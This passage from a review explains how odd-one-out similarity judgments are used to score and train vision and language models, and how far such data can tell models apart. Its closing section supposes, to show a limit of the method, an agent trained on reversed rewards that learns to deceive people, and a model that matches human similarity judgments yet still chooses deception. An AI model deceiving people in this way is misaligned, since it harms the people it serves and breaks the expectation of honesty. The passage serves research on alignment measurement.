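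Finding such a gap in a similarity space takes much more data from a few people. For 32 items in five dimensions, a researcher could collect about 1,110 answers, twice the baseline, from each of several people and fit a separate map from scratch to each person's answers. If a person's own map predicts held-out answers better than the weighted population space does, the population space is missing something. If it doesn't, the population space may still have a gap, because noise can make the person's own map less accurate.

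Repeated questions give a more direct test. The most useful questions to repeat on another day are those for which the personalised map predicts that both answers are equally likely. If the prediction is right, a person should give the same answer twice about half the time. Someone who repeats 45 out of 50 answers is using a distinction that the map doesn't contain, and comparing the items in those questions may reveal what it is. The people tested should include some from outside the original population, and the items should differ in ways that the original collection didn't.

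A researcher who finds a gap can still use the shared map. *Hierarchical Multidimensional Scaling for the Comparison of Musical Performance Styles* (2020), which compares orchestras, gives each one its own positions and links them through a common prior. Applied to people, such a model would start near the population's map and move an item only when a person's answers support the change. Twenty answers would move the items very little, but several hundred could reveal a dimension that nobody else uses.

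## What triplet data can show about models, and how models are trained on it

A neural network can supply the shared map that shortens one person's test, as it did with DreamSim. Many studies instead use people's answers to judge the network. A network that consistently picks the same odd one out as people may organise pictures much as they do, or it may reach the same answers in a different way. How well researchers can distinguish these cases with triplet data depends on how freely they may adjust the network before scoring it.

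### From features to an answer

A network trained on images turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a common way to get an odd-one-out judgment from these features. The researcher calculates the cosine similarity between the features of each pair of images in the triplet, and the image outside the most similar pair is the network's answer. The network's accuracy is the share of triplets on which this answer matches the person's.

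Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measure similarity with inner products instead of cosines. They divide every similarity by a temperature T, then convert the results into probabilities with the choice rule from SPoSE. A high temperature makes the three answers almost equally likely.

Suppose a network has only two features, redness and edibility, with a tomato at (2, 1), a red ball at (2, 0) and a banana at (0, 1). The tomato and the ball have a similarity of 4, the tomato and the banana 1, and the ball and the banana 0. If T is 1, the network picks the banana as the odd one out 94% of the time. A person who is thinking of food would pick the ball.

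The network has the feature this person uses, but redness counts for too much. Dividing redness by four changes the similarities to 0.25, 1 and 0, and the ball becomes the most likely answer, at 54%.

### Linear probing

Researchers call a score based on unchanged features zero-shot. In linear probing, they first use some of the human judgments to fit a matrix W that reweights or mixes the features. If X has one row of features per image, the table of similarities becomes

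$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

When W is the identity matrix, this is the zero-shot score. The number of unknowns in W depends on how much change the researcher allows.

| Permitted change | Numbers to fit, for p features | For 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 0 |
| One weight per feature | p | 1,000 |
| Ten mixtures of features | 10p | 10,000 |
| Any linear change | p² | 1,000,000 |

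None of these numbers depends on n, the number of items. A map fitted from scratch needs new coordinates and new judgments for every item added, but once W is fitted, it can place items that nobody has judged, such as a new photograph of a strawberry.

The largest W has more unknowns than a 66-dimensional map of the 1,854 THINGS objects, which has 122,364 coordinates. If a network has at least as many features as there are images, and no image's features are a linear combination of the others', then for any map of the images there is a W that produces it from the features. Even meaningless features could then reproduce people's judgments of those images. Testing the network on new triplets of the same images wouldn't reveal this problem, so Avitan and Golan test on images not used in the fitting.

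They also add a penalty for changing the features too much:

$$\lambda \min_{\gamma} \lVert W - \gamma I \rVert^2$$

Here I is the identity matrix, γ is the number that brings γI closest to W, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A very strong penalty returns the network to its zero-shot answers. An earlier version penalised the size of W, and a strong penalty could then make a network less accurate than it was without any fitting.

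The earlier version comes from *Human alignment of neural network representations*, which scored a large set of networks on the THINGS judgments in both ways. Training data and training task affected the scores much more than architecture or size did. Linear probing raised accuracy substantially. But the two best networks after probing scored nearly the same even though they had learned very different tasks, one matching images to text and the other sorting images into categories. This left it unclear whether probed accuracy can identify the network most like people.

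### Would the right network win?

Nobody knows which network, if any, organises objects as people do, so real judgments can't show whether the comparison picks the right one. Avitan and Golan therefore replaced the people with 20 vision networks that had different architectures and training tasks. They fitted a full W for each network to 4.5 million THINGS triplets, then used each fitted network in turn as a simulated population.

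To make the simulated answers as noisy as human ones, Avitan and Golan adjusted each network's temperature until its answers were as predictable as those in the THINGS data.

Avitan and Golan then ran the comparison as if the simulated answers were human. They went back to the original features of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers. For each network, they fitted a new W to the simulated answers and used it to predict further answers about images not used in the fitting. The comparison succeeded if the network that had generated the answers was the most accurate. They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes, from 50 triplets to 4.2 million.

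Guessing would identify the right network out of 20 5% of the time. With a few thousand triplets, the comparison succeeded in fewer than 20% of the simulations, and with 100,000 in fewer than half. The success rate then levelled off and was still below 80% at 4.2 million triplets, about 4.6 times the dn log n baseline for 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions. So the amount of data at which the number of SPoSE dimensions stopped growing is not enough to tell the 20 networks apart reliably.

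The success rate didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, so differences in the number of features didn't cause the failures. Adding ten more networks lowered the rate to about 70%.

With these 30 networks, the winner had the right kind of training (with category labels, without labels, or with text) in 73.7% of cases and the right kind of architecture in about 70%. These results are weak, since there were only three kinds of training and two of architecture to choose from.

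After full linear probing, several networks predicted people's THINGS judgments almost as well as the noise ceiling allows, and none was significantly better than all the rest. A researcher who named one network the best on this evidence could easily be wrong.

### Why a network loses on its own answers

In many of the errors, the same network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, ranked first on answers that another network had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own answers, so more than one other network beat them on average.

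To find out why, Avitan and Golan measured how much linear probing had changed each network's distances between the 1,854 images. They also compared each network with the map that VICE had fitted to people's judgments. The networks that did best on human data had started close to that map. Several networks that the comparison often failed to identify had started far from it, and probing had changed their distances a great deal.

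A regression analysis supported the same conclusion. The more probing had changed a network, the smaller its advantage over rivals in predicting its own simulated answers, and the worse it predicted other networks' answers. Networks whose fitted features varied along many dimensions were also harder to identify.

A likely explanation is that all the simulated answers resembled human ones, because every network had been fitted to human answers before it generated any. If the network that generated the answers starts far from people, it has to relearn a large change from noisy data, and the penalty discourages large changes. Another network that starts closer needs only a small change, so it can outperform the one that generated the answers.

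### Accuracy against identifiability

Avitan and Golan tested an obvious remedy, allowing less change, by repeating the simulations with zero-shot scores, with one weight per feature, and with ten mixtures of features. Each time, the network that produced the answers had the same freedom to change as the candidates. The simulations identified the right network more often when the candidates had less freedom, but the networks also predicted people's real judgments much less accurately.

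Neither zero-shot scoring nor full probing is satisfactory. Zero-shot scores keep networks distinct, but they penalise a network that has all the right features in slightly wrong proportions, like the one that gave redness too much weight. Full probing removes that penalty, but it also removes the penalty for much larger differences. The good zero-shot results also come from simulated people whose map exactly matches that of an unchanged network, which is unlikely to be true of any real person.

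A more basic limit, which Avitan and Golan point out, is that their simulations always included the true source among the candidates. A study of people never does, so even a comparison that always identified the true source in simulation would only pick the best of a set of wrong models. The exact success rates also apply only to this set of networks and the THINGS task. Recordings of brain activity, which contain many continuous measurements, might separate networks better or worse.

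They suggest three kinds of remedy:

- Researchers can choose images on which the candidates disagree. The tomato, the ball and the banana separate a network that relies on colour from one that relies on food, whereas many random triplets have the same answer under both. This is adaptive selection with a different aim, since the questions have to separate the candidates instead of locating an item.
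- They can restrict W, for example by allowing only changes as large as the differences between people, or by forbidding negative values so that features can't cancel out.
- They can build networks whose features match people's judgments with little or no fitting.

None of these has yet been shown to bring the success rate on the THINGS task close to 100%.

### Language models as participants

A language model can answer triplet questions in words, so the researcher doesn't need its features. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 openly available models which of two named objects is more similar to a third. They used 128 objects from THINGS and fitted a separate map to each model's answers.

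The researchers used the dn log n rule to set the number of questions. About 30 dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the human map, so with base-2 logarithms the rule gave 30 × 128 × 7, or about 26,900 questions. They collected 35,000 answers per model, 1.9 times what the rule gives with natural logarithms, and kept a fifth of them for testing. A person answering every three seconds would need 29 hours, but fatigue doesn't limit a model, so each model gets its own map.

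They compared each map with the human one from THINGS by Procrustes alignment. Models trained to follow instructions had more human-like maps than those trained only to predict text, and this training was the strongest predictor even after the researchers controlled for the models' other properties. Wider internal layers also helped. Size mattered little after similar controls, and models trained on images as well as text did slightly worse. The main results held up on a second set of 213 emotion words.

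The effect of instruction training is hard to interpret, though, because a model trained only to continue text may often fail to answer the question properly. Its answers would then be noisy, and with 1.5 times the baseline left for fitting, noisy answers give a poor map even if the model's internal features are very human-like. The advantage of instruction-trained models could therefore come partly from how they answer rather than from their features. Repeating some of the questions would help to separate the two, because a noise ceiling for each model would show how good its map could have been.

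A close match also doesn't require a very capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a less human-like map than some open models with much lower scores on reasoning tests. FastText, a far smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well. This suggests that much of the structure in people's judgments of common objects can be learned from which words occur together.

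The same group studied whether language models can change how they judge similarity, as people do. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), three models judged 46 round objects, such as balls and fruit, by size or by kind. The researchers collected 2,500 answers, about seven times the natural-log baseline for two dimensions, for each method of steering a model towards one criterion.

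Telling the models in plain words which criterion to use gave more correct answers than changing their internal activity directly. When the models were asked about kind, their maps correlated with people's at 0.76 to 0.82. When they were asked about size, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.63, and the lowest was not significantly better than chance. When the models were given no criterion, their maps resembled people's judgments of kind more than people's judgments of size.

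Some of the steered models answered about as accurately as people, yet their maps of size still differed from people's, so here again similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar distances.

### What many networks have in common

Networks trained separately often organise images in similar ways. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which parts of this organisation the networks share and whether people share them too. For each of 162 vision networks, they reduced the similarities among 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects to 50 non-negative dimensions. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks.

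Human raters looked at the images that scored highest on a sample of these dimensions. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. The widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by what they are, such as animals or food.

Mahner and colleagues then split each network's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and used each half to predict people's odd-one-out judgments without any probing. The more shared half was right 42% of the time on average and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Networks with more shared dimensions overall also predicted people better (correlation 0.76). But the less shared dimensions contributed just as much to the networks' own similarities, which means that much of what a network represents does little to predict people's choices.

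The accuracy of 42% is low, even for the shared half, and shows how much of the agreement after linear probing comes from the fitting. The result doesn't explain why the networks converge. Architecture, size and the amount of training data made no clear difference, but nearly all the networks learned from photographs people took of things they care about.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026) discuss this problem across text, images, sound and brain recordings in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They accept that separately trained systems often arrive at a similar geometry, but reject the conclusion that this geometry must be a fundamental level of reality. The geometry could instead come from the algorithms that compute embeddings, the way human brains process information, or the environments people live in. A match between a model and people is therefore weaker evidence about the world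 than a match between two fully independent observers would be.

### Training on people's judgments

Researchers can use triplet data to bring a network's similarities closer to people's. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of a network's features to the THINGS judgments. Fitting only the human answers disturbed fine distinctions the network had already learned, such as which photographs are nearest neighbours, and made it worse at other tasks, so they added a term that preserved these distinctions. The transformed features were then better for learning new categories from a few examples and for spotting unusual images.

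Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*, extended this to the whole network with a method called AligNet. It has three steps:

1. They start with a large network trained on images and text, and fit a linear transformation so that its choice probabilities match those VICE estimates from the THINGS judgments. This network becomes the teacher. It learns how divided people are on a triplet as well as which answer is most common.
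2. They apply the teacher to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and group the images into clusters. They then create triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's three probabilities for each.
3. They train other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty keeps the students' parameters close to their original values.

The second step can produce any number of triplets with almost no effort. But these triplets contain no human information beyond what the teacher learned from THINGS, so a model trained on them can learn the teacher's mistakes as easily as what it got right. The teacher predicted 61.7% of people's THINGS judgments, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

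To test the student networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks' choices matched the majority's choice.

| Images in the triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
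| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks improved most when the three images had little in common. One original network, for example, placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, but after training it placed them nearer to other animals. The network that had been best at comparing images within a category did not improve on those comparisons.

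The researchers scored the networks against the majority answer, and the last column shows how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. The students' higher scores in the first row therefore don't mean that they understand people better than people do. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

Training also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. For broadly different images, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

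The students also improved on other tasks. When they had to learn each category from a single labelled example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a set of photographs that commonly fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are better evidence of useful structure than the THINGS score, because the networks weren't trained directly on these tasks.

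Training made the students more alike, as expected, since they shared a single teacher. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks trained towards human similarity in this way, and eight of them had more widely shared dimensions afterwards. A close match to people after such training shows that the method worked, but it is weak evidence about whether the network's original task leads to human-like representations.

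In their 2024 preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores context and differences between individuals and cultures. They also warn that a perfect match with human judgments may be undesirable, because those judgments contain errors and contradictions.

### Teaching video models about social scenes

AligNet needed the THINGS dataset to train its teacher, but Garcia and Isik (2025) used a far smaller dataset in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments from 245 people on 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They trained on 24,096 triplets from 200 of the clips and tested on the other 50. If the similarity space of those 200 clips has ten dimensions, the training set is about 2.3 times the dn log n baseline.

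Their loss has two parts. One compares distances within a triplet, using the same kind of margin as soft ordinal embedding. The other compares the network's distances across a larger group of clips with how often people kept each pair together. Training changed less than 2% of each network's parameters.

After training on human judgments, V-JEPA 2.1, one of the video networks, explained 0.165 of the variance in human similarities, up from 0.058. The noise ceiling was 0.213. Before training, none of the vision networks matched the 0.134 reached by a language model that read only captions of the clips. Garcia and Isik also trained V-JEPA 2.1 on the similarity of the captions instead of on human judgments. That version reached only 0.123, so learning what the captions contain doesn't fully explain the gain.

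The ceiling is low partly because the test data are sparse. The 368 test triplets cover 637 pairs of clips, so each pair's similarity rests on fewer than two answers on average. The improvement is still clear, with a resampling test giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.173 for the gain.

The trained network kept its ability to recognise actions, scoring 80.3% on a standard test compared with 78.2% before. It also got better at classifying interactions between moving geometric shapes, from 55% to 81%, although it had trained only on clips of real people. The only decline was a small one in how well its features predicted whether the people in a clip were communicating.

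Garcia and Isik combined all the participants' answers, so the network learned what the group tends to see. The participants were recruited through a US university and were 19.5 years old on average, and the researchers caution that people elsewhere may see social scenes differently.

### Stating the criterion

All of these methods give each pair of images a single similarity, regardless of the criterion. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick the odd one out based on a stated aspect, such as lighting or pose. They collected 1.04 million votes on about 24,000 triplets of computer-generated images. People judged each triplet on more than ten aspects on average, and five people judged most combinations of triplet and aspect.

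They then trained a network that takes two images and a written aspect and rates how similar the images are in that aspect. It matched a randomly chosen person's vote on new triplets 64.7% of the time. The best existing model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 58.4%. DreamSim, which ignores the stated aspect, reached 50.5%.

Wang and colleagues compare these figures with a human consensus of 67.5%, which is the chance that two randomly chosen votes agree. A model can score higher than that by always giving the most common answer. If four of five people agree, two random votes match 68% of the time, while the majority answer matches 80% of the votes. For a consensus of 67.5%, the best possible score is between 67.5% and 82%, so the remaining gap may be several times larger than the very small one this comparison suggests.

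The network also can't fully separate one aspect from another. When the aspect was the number of objects and the reference image showed a pair of ducks, it gave other pairs of ducks a higher similarity than pairs of other things. It is also slower to run than earlier measures. A model generated the aspects, so the data may lack some that people would notice. On images from other editing and graphics programs, the network was still ten percentage points from the human consensus, compared with nearly 16 for the best alternative.

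Stating the aspect makes the target clearer, but the target still represents a group. Unlike the personalised models, these training methods don't account for who gave each answer, so even a network that reproduced the pooled map perfectly would mispredict individuals' judgments.

### From similar representations to shared values

A model that groups actions as people do might more easily learn which actions people approve of. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They collected people's value judgments of actions described in short texts, along with similarity judgments from people and from several language models. They then trained AI agents that repeatedly chose an action and received a reward based on the human value judgments. The experiments covered ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and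 fairness.

Agents whose similarities were closer to people's explored more safely while they were learning and generalised better to new actions. A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent estimates the value of an untried action a from actions b that it has already tried:

$$\hat v(a) = \frac{\sum_b k(a,b)\,v(b)}{\sum_b k(a,b)}$$

Here v is the value people gave to a known action, and k is that action's similarity to the new one. Suppose people gave lying to a customer a value of −1 and returning a lost wallet a value of +1, and the agent is considering whether to hide a fault from a buyer. If its similarities are human-like, say 0.9 to lying and 0.1 to returning the wallet, it estimates −0.8 and can avoid the action without having tried it. If both similarities are 0.5, it estimates zero and may have to hide the fault, causing harm, to learn that the action is bad.

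The values in this calculation come entirely from the rewards. Human-like similarities help an agent learn faster, whatever it is rewarded for. If someone reversed every reward, the same similarities would give an estimate of +0.8, and the agent would learn to deceive people just as efficiently.

More triplet judgments wouldn't fill this gap, for the same reason that they can't reveal opposite tastes in art. A model could give the same answer as a person on every triplet about honesty and deception and still choose deception. To find out which it prefers, researchers could, for example, ask it to rate the actions or observe which one it chooses.
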